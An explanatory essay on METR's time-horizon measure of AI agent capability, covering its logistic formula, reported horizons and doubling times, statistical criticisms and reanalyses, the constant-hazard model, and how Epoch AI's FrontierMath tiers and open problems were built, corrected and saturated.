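chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the length of the task and h is the model's 50% horizon. METR fits h and the slope to the model's successes and failures. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is 50%. With base-2 logarithms, the slope is how much the log-odds of success fall each time the task length doubles.

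This is the formula from item response theory, with log h as the capability and log t as the difficulty. METR bases a task's difficulty on how long it takes people instead of estimating it from models' answers, so a model's horizon doesn't depend on which other models METR has tested. METR also fits one slope per model, while the usual method fits one per question.

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of one hour and a slope of 0.6. A four-hour task is two doublings longer than the horizon, so the log-odds of success are −1.2 and the chance is 23%. An 80% chance means odds of four to one, or log-odds of 1.39. The model's 80% horizon is therefore 1.39/0.6 = 2.3 doublings shorter than an hour, which is about 12 minutes.

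The 12-minute figure is fairly typical of the models in the original paper, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. Claude Opus 4.5 had a much bigger gap. In late 2025, METR estimated its 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon at only 27 minutes, nearly 11 times shorter. GPT-5's horizons, as reported by tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, were 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes. The two horizons are enough to work out each model's slope, which is about 0.56 for GPT-5 and 0.41 for Opus 4.5, and then the rest of its curve:

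| Task length | GPT-5's chance of success | Claude Opus 4.5's chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% | 96% |
| 27 minutes | 79% | 80% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% | 61% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 35% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 17% | 33% |

Opus 4.5 outperforms GPT-5 only on longer tasks. The two models are about equal on half-hour tasks, and Opus 4.5's curve is slightly lower on one-minute tasks. If its curve were as steep as GPT-5's, Opus 4.5 would have an 80% horizon of 53 minutes.

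The evidence that Opus 4.5 was no more reliable than GPT-5 on short tasks is weaker than it looks, because the fitted curve has only two adjustable numbers. METR points out that if a model gets better at very long tasks, the best-fitting curve becomes flatter, which can lower the 80% horizon even if the model does just as well on short tasks as before. A more flexible curve would avoid the problem, but fitting one well takes more tasks than METR had. A model's actual results on tasks of about half an hour are a safer guide to its reliability at that length than the fitted curve.

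Horizons at higher success probabilities are even harder to measure. In the worked example, the formula gives a 99% horizon of about 18 seconds, but that number depends almost entirely on the assumed shape of the curve. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon properly would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of lengths. It would also require that far fewer than 1% of the tasks be faulty. If mistakes made 2% of the tasks impossible, even a perfect model would score only 98%, and its measured 99% horizon would be zero.

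### The results so far

In March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the longest 50% horizon, at about 50 minutes, and the horizons of frontier models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. A later version of the paper puts the doubling time at 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. It also includes OpenAI's o3, which had a horizon of about 110 minutes. GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, so horizons grew more than 3,000-fold in about six years. The 80% horizons grew at almost the same rate, doubling every 204 days.

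Progress has since sped up. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months and horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on METR's newer tasks with checkable answers. At that rate, horizons grow about tenfold in a year, compared with 3.3-fold when they double every seven months.

| METR published | Model | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | about 50 minutes |
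| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours |
| November 2026 | best public models | up to 27 hours |

The rise from 50 minutes to 27 hours is about five doublings in 20 months, or one every four months. This is only a rough check on METR's figure, because METR changed its task suite during that period and corrected a mistake in its curve fitting in March 2026. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, gives a looser figure of about a working week for the tasks that the newest models can finish, and a rise to 40 hours would mean one doubling every 3.6 months. Faisal also reports that most of the human times in the newest suite are estimates. Still, the acceleration is too large to be explained by small changes in method, because horizons that kept doubling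 every seven months would have reached only about six hours by November 2026.

### How precise the numbers are

A single model's horizon is quite uncertain. METR estimates the uncertainty by bootstrapping, in which it randomly resamples task groups, tasks and attempts thousands of times and recalculates the horizon each time. For Claude Opus 4.5, the 95% confidence interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The intervals extend so far upward because the suite had few tasks long enough for these models to fail. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, describes measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with the suite METR used in early 2026.

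Beating the previous record by 10% or 20% therefore means very little. The trend is more reliable than the individual horizons, because much of the error is the same for every model. If the suite contains unusually easy tasks, all the horizons come out too long, but the time they take to double hardly changes. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, a systematic error in human completion times as large as the typical difference between people changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but no variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10%.

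For long-range forecasts, the doubling time also matters much more than the exact starting point. Kwa and colleagues illustrate this with OpenAI's o1, which had a horizon of 39 minutes. Reaching one month of working time (167 hours) from there takes about eight doublings, or 4.8 years at 218 days each. If o1's true horizon were half as long, this would take 0.6 years longer, whereas a doubling time twice as long would add 4.8 years.

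An error that affects only the long tasks would be more serious. Most of the longer tasks in METR's suite have no measured human times, and Tom Cunningham of METR has pointed out that systematic mistakes in the estimates could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. For example, if METR's estimates for tasks above four hours were all twice the true length, progress would look faster than it was, because the error would inflate recent models' horizons, which depend on those tasks, but barely change the horizons of older models.

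### Why forecasters took it up

METR's chart of horizons against release dates spread quickly. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, called METR's measure the best available benchmark for extrapolating to very capable AI, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*.

Time horizons are appealing partly because most people can picture an hour or a week of a programmer's work. Cotra, who works at METR, considers human time the most useful way to make benchmark results intuitive.

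A familiar unit also makes it easier for forecasters to say in advance what would change their minds. ryan_greenblatt (2025) recalls in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* having thought that very fast progress in 2025 might mean an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes. The post estimates that horizons doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days historically, and concludes that progress was somewhat, but not dramatically, faster than before.

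The formula also has no maximum, so a horizon can be an hour, a month or a century. Forecasters extrapolate h, the position of the curve, so the S-shape that makes percentage scores awkward does not affect the trend. But METR can measure a month-long horizon only if it has tasks of about that length, which are expensive to build and to time.

Finally, the trend was simple. Time horizons doubled at a steady rate, which appears as a straight line on a logarithmic chart. METR found that an exponential curve fitted models released up to March 2025 much better than either a linear trend or a hyperbola, which rises to infinity by a fixed date. Forecasters have since had to choose which trend to extrapolate, because the doubling time over the whole period is about twice as long as the recent one.

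The exponential trend can't continue all the way to human-level AI, if that means AI that succeeds at least half the time on every task experts can do, however long. Such an AI would have an infinite 50% horizon, so horizons would have to grow faster than exponentially at some point before then. The data don't show when that would start. Equal multiples of human time may also represent unequal amounts of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) finds that models got from 3 to 30 minutes much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, another tenfold increase.

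### Common misreadings

A time horizon is measured in the hours a task takes a person, though many people take it to be how long a model can work on its own. When AI models succeed at a task, they usually finish it several times faster than a person would, so a model with a two-hour horizon might complete a two-hour task in half an hour. Running all night without making any progress would not raise a model's horizon.

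A set of short tasks doesn't count as a long task. Solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems would take a person a thousand hours, but METR would treat it as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could do the problems separately. METR is looking for work that is hard to split up, such as debugging a complicated system where each repair reveals a new fault.

Models often complete tasks longer than their time horizon and fail shorter ones. o3 completed several tasks of more than four hours, despite its horizon of about 110 minutes. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* wrongly describes a model's result as the longest task it can complete, although the same page later explains the calculation correctly.

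A 50% horizon is an average across tasks, and a model's chance of success can vary widely between tasks of the same length. METR examined tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, a range that includes GPT-5's horizon. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again won't help a user whose task is one that the model always fails.

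A model's time horizon also doesn't apply to all work that takes a person that long. METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they come with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks where a model operates a computer by looking at the screen than on software and reasoning tasks. METR's January 2026 note puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

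Even within software, METR recommends thinking of a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new employee or a freelancer, since someone who already knows the project could be much quicker. A manager deciding what to delegate also needs to know how often the model fails and how long its work takes to check. Some tasks are worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time, and a 50% horizon gives little idea of how long those tasks can be.

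## Whether human working time measures how hard a task is for an AI

METR's formula sets a task's difficulty for an AI equal to the logarithm of the time a skilled person needs to complete it. This assumes that tasks that take people longer are also harder for models, and that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty, whether from one minute to two or from ten hours to twenty. If difficulty rose unevenly, horizons would still rank models correctly, but doubling a horizon would require a larger improvement in ability in some parts of the scale than in others.

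### Human time as a predictor

On METR's original suite, human time accounted for 83% of the variation between tasks in models' average success rate. A reader commenting on *How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025), a critical LessWrong post, recalculated this without the SWAA tasks, which take people 30 seconds or less, and got 51%. A METR researcher replied that narrowing the range of lengths always lowers this figure. If every task took 47 minutes, for example, human time couldn't explain any of the differences between them. That is true, but the tasks that matter for current models all take longer than a minute, and length doesn't explain about half of the variation among those.

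Other collections of tasks give similar results. *BRIDGE* (2026) estimated difficulty across several benchmarks using only which models solved which tasks, and found that it rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. The same method gave a doubling time of about six months for horizons, close to METR's original result. But this relationship is an average, and individual tasks can lie far from it. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) used the difficulty of 1,676 tasks to predict their human times, and the rank correlation between predicted and actual times was only 0.42, where 1 would mean a perfect ordering.

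On some task sets, human working time predicts AI success weakly or not at all. OpenAI's SWE-Lancer benchmark consists of freelance software jobs with known prices. Those prices should track the hours of work involved, but they don't correlate with a model's success rate. A METR researcher who lists this among the limits of time horizons says the reason is unknown to them. METR also found a low correlation between human time and model success on questions about videos. Anyone measuring a time horizon in a new field therefore has to check first that human time predicts success there.

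### A flat stretch from 2 to 30 minutes

Drew Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, tested in October 2026 whether every doubling adds the same difficulty. They used the results of 26 AI models on the 228 tasks in METR's enlarged suite, and replaced the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve, f:

log-odds of success = capability − slope × f(log₂ t)

All the models share the same function f, whose slope can change anywhere but is never negative. METR's formula is the special case in which f is a straight line. In the fuller of the two versions, each task's difficulty can also deviate from the curve, and related tasks share part of that deviation. The estimate of a task's difficulty then depends on both its human time and which models solved it.

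The fitted curve is close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. On average, a 30-minute task in METR's suite is barely harder for a model than a 2-minute one, so a small gain in capability is enough to move a model from 2-minute tasks to 30-minute ones. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

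To check that the bend wasn't a result of overfitting, Nguyen and Fithian split the 79 families of related tasks into five groups and predicted each group's results from the other four. Both curved versions did better than a straight line on all 12 of their accuracy measures. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, such as GPT-4. For the strongest models, the curved and straight versions nearly coincide, so the flat stretch hardly affects a forecast that starts from a current model's horizon.

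The older part of METR's chart is less distorted than one might expect. Nguyen and Fithian plotted the capabilities from their formula without converting them to minutes. After rescaling, these capabilities matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's corrected horizons did. METR fits each model's curve to all the tasks at once, so the straight line passes through the flat stretch. The chart seems to track capability well but show the wrong number of minutes for some models.

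The bigger worry is that the straight line may not continue for tasks longer than 30 hours, because METR's suite has none. If difficulty levelled off again between, say, one week and one month, measured horizons would rise sharply even if the models had barely improved. Horizons would seem to stall if difficulty rose more steeply in that range.

Tasks of the same length also differ in difficulty, which makes an 80% horizon ambiguous. It could be the length at which a model has an 80% chance of completing a task of average difficulty, or the length at which it succeeds in 80% of attempts at randomly chosen tasks. The random-task horizon is shorter because some of those tasks are very hard and lower the average success rate. According to *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026), the choice changes 80% horizons by about a factor of ten. METR pools all attempts at tasks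 of a given length, so its figure is closer to the random-task horizon, which is probably more useful to someone who can't tell in advance which tasks will be hard for a model.

### How a better result can lower a horizon

In March 2026 METR published a note by Alexander Barry, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, which refitted the data with eleven other methods. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

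Both changes have the same cause. For tasks far shorter than a model's horizon, a steep logistic curve predicts almost certain success, but even the best models sometimes fail easy tasks. The fitting procedure adds a penalty for each result, equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability the curve assigned to it. The penalty for a failure is 6.9 if the curve predicted a 99.9% chance of success and 3.0 if it predicted 95%. A few failures on easy tasks are therefore enough to make a flatter curve fit best. Because few long tasks constrain the curve, the flatter curve also reaches 50% at a longer task length.

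Suppose a model succeeds on 60% of eight-hour tasks, and compare two curves that both pass through that point:

| Slope | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 16 hours | 1 hour 28 minutes |
| 0.8 | 11 hours 22 minutes | 3 hours 25 minutes |

If the flatter curve fit best only because the model failed a few two-minute tasks, then solving those tasks would make the steeper curve fit better and lower the model's 50% horizon by almost five hours.

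Barry showed this by taking Claude Opus 4.6's real results and changing only those on tasks shorter than 15 minutes, so that the model succeeded every time. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. Opus 4.6 was the only model he tested whose 50% horizon fell much, because its horizon was closest to the length of the suite's longest tasks. Every new record holder is in that position when it comes out, so the problem most affects the horizon that is quoted most widely.

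The mistake METR corrected that month worked the same way. A term in the fitting formula penalised steep slopes, which flattened all the curves. Removing the term cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

In Barry's tests, giving all the models one common slope predicted results on unseen tasks best. Estimating a separate slope for each model apparently adds more noise than information. This casts further doubt on the claim that Opus 4.5 is much less reliable than its 50% horizon suggests, which rests on its unusually flat curve. METR had said in January that it kept the simple curve partly to make the method easy to understand, and that the 80% horizon began as a kind of afterthought. Barry adds that most of the alternatives stay inside the published confidence intervals, but those intervals are so wide that this is only weak reassurance.

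### Errors in the human times

The formula treats each task's length as exact, but Barry estimates that 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of three of the task's true length, and 80% of researchers' guesses within a factor of four.

Random errors like these inflate the horizons of the strongest models. Those horizons depend on the longest tasks, which are disproportionately ones whose lengths are too high because of a slow participant or an overestimate. Barry estimated the effect by adding more noise to the lengths, recording how far the horizons moved, and extrapolating back to zero noise. Frontier 50% horizons were about 30% lower after this correction, though he can't rule out anything between no reduction and 60%. A cruder test, which treated every task above eight hours as exactly eight hours long, lowered recent horizons by only 10–15%.

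In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis of November 2026, counting failed human attempts moved the numbers by 28–47% in the opposite direction to Barry's correction for noise. Taken at face value, the two adjustments would roughly cancel, but nobody has yet made both in a single analysis. Allowing for uncertainty in the human times also widened the confidence intervals by 14%. The doubling time barely changed in any of these variations.

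METR may have had stronger people working on the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler points out could bias the measured doubling time. He has asked METR for the data to test this. Suppose the people who did eight-hour tasks worked twice as fast as those who did one-minute tasks, with a gradual change in between. An ordinary professional would then need 16 hours for the "eight-hour" tasks. A measured rise in horizons from one minute to eight hours would be 9.9 doublings instead of 8.9, and the true doubling time would be about 10% shorter than the measured one. If the difference appeared only among the longest tasks, it would distort the recent trend much more.

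### Whose time counts

Working time depends on who does the task, so even with perfect timing, researchers would have to choose whose time to measure. METR's participants are skilled but new to each task. Kwa and colleagues found that people new to a code base took several times as long as its maintainers on the same tasks.

If newcomers took five times as long as maintainers, a model with a horizon of 27 hours in newcomers' time would have a horizon of 5.4 hours in maintainers' time. The doubling time would be the same on both measures as long as the ratio stayed constant, but at one doubling every 3.6 months, forecasts of when models reach a given horizon would differ by a little over eight months.

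Newcomers' and maintainers' times are both reasonable measures, but they suit different purposes. A newcomer's time is a fair comparison for a model, which also starts without knowing the project, and it suits a manager who would otherwise hire a freelancer. A company that wants to know how much time AI would save its existing staff needs the maintainers' time. METR's hours would overstate that saving because they come from newcomers, who take longer.

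People also fail at tasks, and a fixed 50% threshold does not account for this. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes measuring the longest tasks on which a model is at least as reliable as METR's human participants. This length doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period, and the post forecasts human-level horizons in roughly 2026 or 2027. METR gives the human success rates little weight because participants had poor incentives to finish long tasks. The post argues that even an imperfect human comparison is better than none.

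METR's position is more convincing, because people often gave up for reasons unrelated to difficulty. The new measure also exaggerates the trend. It is the point where the model's falling success curve crosses the human curve, and when the two curves are nearly parallel, a small improvement in the model moves that point a long way.

*The "Length" of "Horizons"* raises a more philosophical objection by asking whether a good measure of ability should also describe differences between people. It seems odd to say that Isaac Newton or James Watt had a longer time horizon than his contemporaries. But METR's hours describe tasks, and they only have to predict which tasks a model will fail. They could do that well even if they were useless for comparing people.

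### The constant-hazard model

Nothing so far explains why success should fall with length at all. Toby Ord offered a simple explanation in 2025. Suppose that in every minute's worth of human work a model runs the same small risk of a fatal mistake. In statistics this risk is the hazard. If it is constant, the chance of getting through a task halves each time the task grows by one horizon, just as a radioactive sample halves with each half-life:

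chance of success = (1/2)^(t/h)

The table compares this with a logistic curve with a slope of 0.6, for a model with a one-hour horizon.

| Task length | Constant hazard | Logistic curve, slope 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes 45 seconds | 96% | 92% |
| 15 minutes | 84% | 77% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 25% | 35% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 23% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 14% |

Under a constant hazard, the 80% horizon is always 0.32 times the 50% horizon, because (1/2)^0.32 is 0.8. On the logistic curve, the ratio depends on the slope, and a slope of 0.6 gives 0.20. METR's first set of models had ratios between about 0.17 and 0.25, GPT-5's was 0.18, and Claude Opus 4.5's was 0.09. METR's 80% horizons are probably too low, for the reasons Barry gives, but with his noise correction and a common slope, Opus 4.6's ratio is still 0.19. All these ratios are below 0.32, which means real models do worse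 on short tasks than they would under a constant hazard, and better on long ones.

Ord gave up the idea in 2026. By then Gus Hamilton had fitted a more general formula, the Weibull curve, in which the hazard can rise or fall during a task:

chance of success = e^(−(t/s)^k)

Here s sets the length scale. A k of 1 gives the constant hazard, and a k below 1 means the risk per minute falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found k values between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models and about 0.37 for people. Ord concluded that AI agents become less likely to fail the further they get. This could be because most fatal mistakes happen early, when the agent is choosing an approach.

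Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that the conclusion doesn't follow. A model could have a constant hazard within every task, with a half-life of 15 minutes on half of all tasks and four hours on the other half. Averaged over all tasks, it would succeed 80% of the time at about 10 minutes and 50% at about 45 minutes. The ratio of these times is 0.22, which is within the range METR measured. The hazard would seem to fall only because the tasks with the short half-life fail first and drop out. Zhao proves that any logistic horizon curve with a ratio of one quarter or less could come from such a mixture.

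METR's tasks probably do vary like this. In 83% of cases, a model's repeated attempts at the same task either all succeeded or all failed. Nguyen and Fithian would expect about 60% if only length mattered and the attempts were independent.

Repeated attempts can in principle separate the two explanations, since they show how much tasks differ in difficulty for a given model. Zhao used them to reanalyse METR's data and found no evidence that the hazard falls during a task. For some frontier models it seemed to rise. But the calculation assumes that the first hour of a ten-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task, which may not be true.

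Zhao tested that requirement on chains of simple arithmetic, in which a 24-step task was the first half of a 48-step task. The small open model Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 attempts when they were the whole task, but in 573 of 800 when 24 more steps followed. Most of the difference seemed to come from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, did even worse on the shared steps of its longer tasks. Arithmetic chains differ greatly from software projects, but the result shows that a record of which tasks a model finished isn't enough to work out when it failed. To work that out, METR would have to record at fixed checkpoints whether each attempt was still on track.

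For forecasting, the constant-hazard formula is best used as a rule of thumb for tasks close to a model's horizon, because it is badly wrong on much longer ones. At four times the horizon, it predicts 6% success where the logistic curve gives 23%. The difference matters because a user who can easily check answers might well run a model that succeeds about one time in four.

### Fourteen tasks and their public topics

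All these methods need enough tasks near the horizon. In 2025, the best models' horizons rose from about one hour to nearly five, but *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR's suite had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long. The post calls it absurd that people based investments and research plans on so few tasks.

A handful of tasks can strongly affect a model's estimated horizon, as happened with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It succeeded on about 60% of tasks between one and two hours long, which suggests a horizon above an hour. But it failed all six tasks between two and four hours long, most of them cybersecurity contests, and that pulled its estimated horizon below an hour. According to the post, Anthropic may have limited its models' training for such work because it was worried about misuse. If so, the score partly reflected a policy decision.

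The topics were also public, because the paper that introduced the HCAST tasks describes each one. The tasks in this range were mostly cybersecurity and machine-learning jobs. A developer could raise its models' horizon by training them on similar work, perhaps without meaning to, since AI companies want their models to have these skills anyway.

METR's researchers accepted much of this. One of them, who co-wrote the original paper, ranked the number and choice of tasks among the main reasons people overrate time horizons. METR has also said that, like most benchmark developers, it mostly writes tasks that models can't do yet but might manage within one or two years, which probably biases the suite towards skills that companies are already working on.

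They rejected the post's further claim that the exponential trend follows almost automatically from fitting logistic curves. A METR researcher fitted straight lines instead and still got an exponential trend. The researcher attributed this to task lengths being spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale and models' average scores rising steadily. The critic came to think that the choice of curve mattered little and that the choice of topics was the more serious problem.

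Barry's note includes a partial test of whether models were trained on the suite. About 15% of the tasks are fully public. Excluding them changed most models' 50% horizons by at most 10%, but cut Opus 4.6's by 40%, from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of that drop came from RE-Bench, where Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them, and Opus 4.6 is also unusually good at similar optimisation problems elsewhere. The high scores are therefore probably genuine, but five tasks were enough to add almost five hours to a horizon. The test also can't detect training on the topics of the private tasks, which anyone can look up.

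METR has since enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228, adding 73 HCAST tasks, removing 15 and revising 53, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). By March 2026, however, the best model's horizon had reached about 12 hours, and the suite again had few tasks of that length.

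## Adding harder tasks: tiered problem sets and longer test suites

METR's formula for time horizons has no maximum, but METR can measure a long horizon only with tasks that the model sometimes fails. If a model solved every task, a longer horizon would always fit its results better, so the best-fitting horizon would be infinite. If it failed only a few, the upper end of the estimate would depend almost entirely on those few. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) points out that when the hard questions ran out, MMLU scores bunched just below the maximum, whereas METR's confidence intervals became extremely wide.

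Suppose a tester uses five 16-hour tasks to decide whether a model's horizon is 16 or 64 hours. With a slope of 0.6, a model with a 16-hour horizon has a 50% chance of solving each task, and one with a 64-hour horizon has a 77% chance. If the tester decides on 64 hours whenever the model solves at least four tasks, the decision will be wrong about a quarter of the time. With 50 such tasks and a suitable cut-off, it would be wrong about 2% of the time. Giving the model more attempts at the same five tasks helps much less, because a model tends to either always solve or always fail a given task.

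When researchers don't have hard enough tasks, they have to assume how a model would perform on them. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* measures how long a task can be before the model can no longer do it without writing out its reasoning. GPT-6 Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks used, so the researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks, with lengths from 2 to 96 hours, and assumed it would score zero on all of them. The estimated horizon is then finite, but its value depends partly on these assumed scores.

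### How Epoch AI built FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a large attempt to write sufficiently hard tasks in advance. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* says Tiers 1 to 3 run from undergraduate problems to exploratory problems for an advanced graduate student. Tier 4 is research-level mathematics. The original set had 300 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and 50 in Tier 4, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. A typical problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours, and the hardest take several days.

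*FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) explains how Epoch AI made the benchmark's first problems. More than 60 mathematicians contributed, including professors, Fields medallists and people who write questions for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Each problem had to be new and unpublished, with an answer that a computer can check, such as a large whole number or a matrix. The chance of guessing correctly had to be below 1%, compared with 25% on MMLU.

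Other experts reviewed each problem for mistakes and ambiguities and assessed its difficulty rating. FrontierMath's difficulty levels therefore come from expert judgement, while METR's are based mainly on how long people take to complete the tasks.

During a test, the model can reason at length and run Python code. It then submits a short program that returns its answer, and gets one point if the answer is correct and none otherwise.

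### Tier 4 from 5% to 97.6%

Epoch AI added Tier 4 to FrontierMath in July 2025, when the best model scored about 5%. Fourteen months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) from the Chinese technology site QbitAI. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds the score to 98%. The intermediate scores come from Epoch AI's page on the original version and two of its newsletters, *FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

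| Date | Model | Tier 4 score | Private problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | best at launch | about 5% | 2 or 3 of 48 |
| Late 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 13% | 6 of 48 |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 19% | 9 of 48 |
| Early 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | 18 of 48 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | 40 of 41 |

In November 2025, Epoch AI gave models ten times as many tokens on FrontierMath because more and more of them were running out. A much bigger change came in June 2026, after an AI-assisted review. Epoch AI corrected 123 problems and removed 5 in Tiers 1 to 3, and corrected 12 and removed 7 in Tier 4, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). In total, 42% of the problems had contained errors. The corrected set has 295 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and 43 in Tier 4, two of which are public.

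In 2024, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated from second reviews of a random sample that about one problem in 20 had an error. The later figure is eight times as high. A problem that takes a specialist days to solve also takes a long time to check, so the answers in a benchmark's hardest tier are the most difficult to audit. AI models helped greatly in finding the errors, but only once they had become good at this kind of mathematics.

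The errors also lowered the highest score a model could get. Epoch AI corrected or removed 19 of the original 50 problems in Tier 4. If no model could have scored on any of those 19, the maximum was about 62%, although some of the errors may not have prevented a model from scoring. Epoch AI's *AI in math* lists an October 2025 estimate that the models of the time could solve less than 70% of FrontierMath. They had solved 57% of the problems at least once. The later review found no errors in 58% of the problems. The solved problems and the error-free problems may not be the same ones, but many problems that seemed too hard for AI were probably faulty rather than too hard.

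Forecasters had to predict both how fast models would improve and how Epoch AI would handle the errors in the test. In the spring of 2026, traders on the Manifold prediction market *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* considered 60–70% the most likely range for the best score by the end of the year. They gave a score of 90% or more a 4% chance, even though the rules allowed for a corrected version of the test.

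The corrections cannot account for the whole rise after GPT-5.4 Pro. Even if all 18 problems it solved had survived the revision and it had also solved all 12 corrected ones, it would have scored 30 out of 41, or 73%, which is 24 points below GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI's access to some of the problems probably doesn't explain its models' high scores. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has 28 of the 48 private problems in the original Tier 4, along with their solutions. But GPT-5.4 Pro solved only 25% of those 28, compared with 55% of the 20 that Epoch AI held back. GPT-6 Astra missed only one problem, so it solved nearly all of the held-back problems still in the set.

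### Milestones without distances

Tiers give forecasters an ordered set of milestones. A prediction that some model will solve half of Tier 4 by a certain date is easy to check, and "research-level mathematics" means more to most people than a number on a capability scale. The order is only approximate, since models solve some Tier 4 problems long before they finish the easier tiers.

But the labels don't show how far apart the tiers are. Tier 4 could be one month of progress above Tier 3 or five years. Measuring the distance requires giving several models both sets, and faulty problems can distort the result. The table gives the pre-revision gap in log-odds between two models' scores on Tiers 1 to 3 and on Tier 4.

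| Model | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 | Gap in log-odds | Gap if no model could score on faulty problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38% | 19% | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 50% | 38% | 0.5 | 1.5 |

In the raw scores, the gap between Tier 4 and the lower tiers is much smaller for GPT-5.4 Pro than for the earlier model, but this could be entirely because GPT-5.4 Pro is approaching the ceiling on the lower tiers. The last column divides each score by the highest possible score, which would be 57% for Tiers 1 to 3 and 62% for Tier 4 if all the faulty problems were unanswerable. After this adjustment, the gap is the same for both models. The exact match is partly luck, because a score on 48 problems can easily be off by six or seven points.

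### Problems without an answer key

A fifth tier written the same way would need problems that experts can solve but the best models can't, and those are getting hard to find. Epoch AI instead began collecting problems that nobody has solved. It launched *FrontierMath: Open Problems* as a pilot in January 2026 and expanded it to 50 problems in July.

Each problem comes with a verifier, a program that can check a proposed solution without needing a known solution to compare it with. One problem asks for a Hadamard matrix of order 668, which is a 668-by-668 grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. Finding one is extremely hard, but a computer can check a candidate by comparing all 222,778 pairs of rows.

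Epoch AI runs each model on every problem four times, with up to a million output tokens per attempt. A solution counts only after a mathematician confirms it, according to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026). The set also has tiers, which rank problems by how significant mathematicians would find a solution rather than by difficulty, so an important problem could turn out to be easier than a minor one. The fixed list is still useful because it shows what share of interesting problems AI can solve, whereas news reports mostly cover the successes.

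The first AI solution to one of the open problems came in March 2026. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that it settled a conjecture that the mathematicians Will Brian and Paul Larson had published in 2019 and tried several times to prove. The problem was in the "Moderately Interesting" category, but Epoch AI later decided it wasn't notable enough and removed it. The change log on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* open problems page lists five removals by mid-September. Two problems were removed because their verifiers might have failed to recognise correct solutions, and one because its solution might be too large to check.

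It can also be hard to decide who solved a problem. In August 2026, Epoch AI provisionally marked the Hadamard problem as solved by AI, after an Anthropic researcher credited three people and Claude with the solution. A day earlier, it had marked another problem as solved by humans, although one of the solvers considered the human and AI contributions practically impossible to separate. In September, Epoch AI introduced the label "human + AI" for problems that people solved by actively directing a model, and applied it to several. A forecast of how many of these problems AI will solve therefore needs to specify how much human help is allowed.

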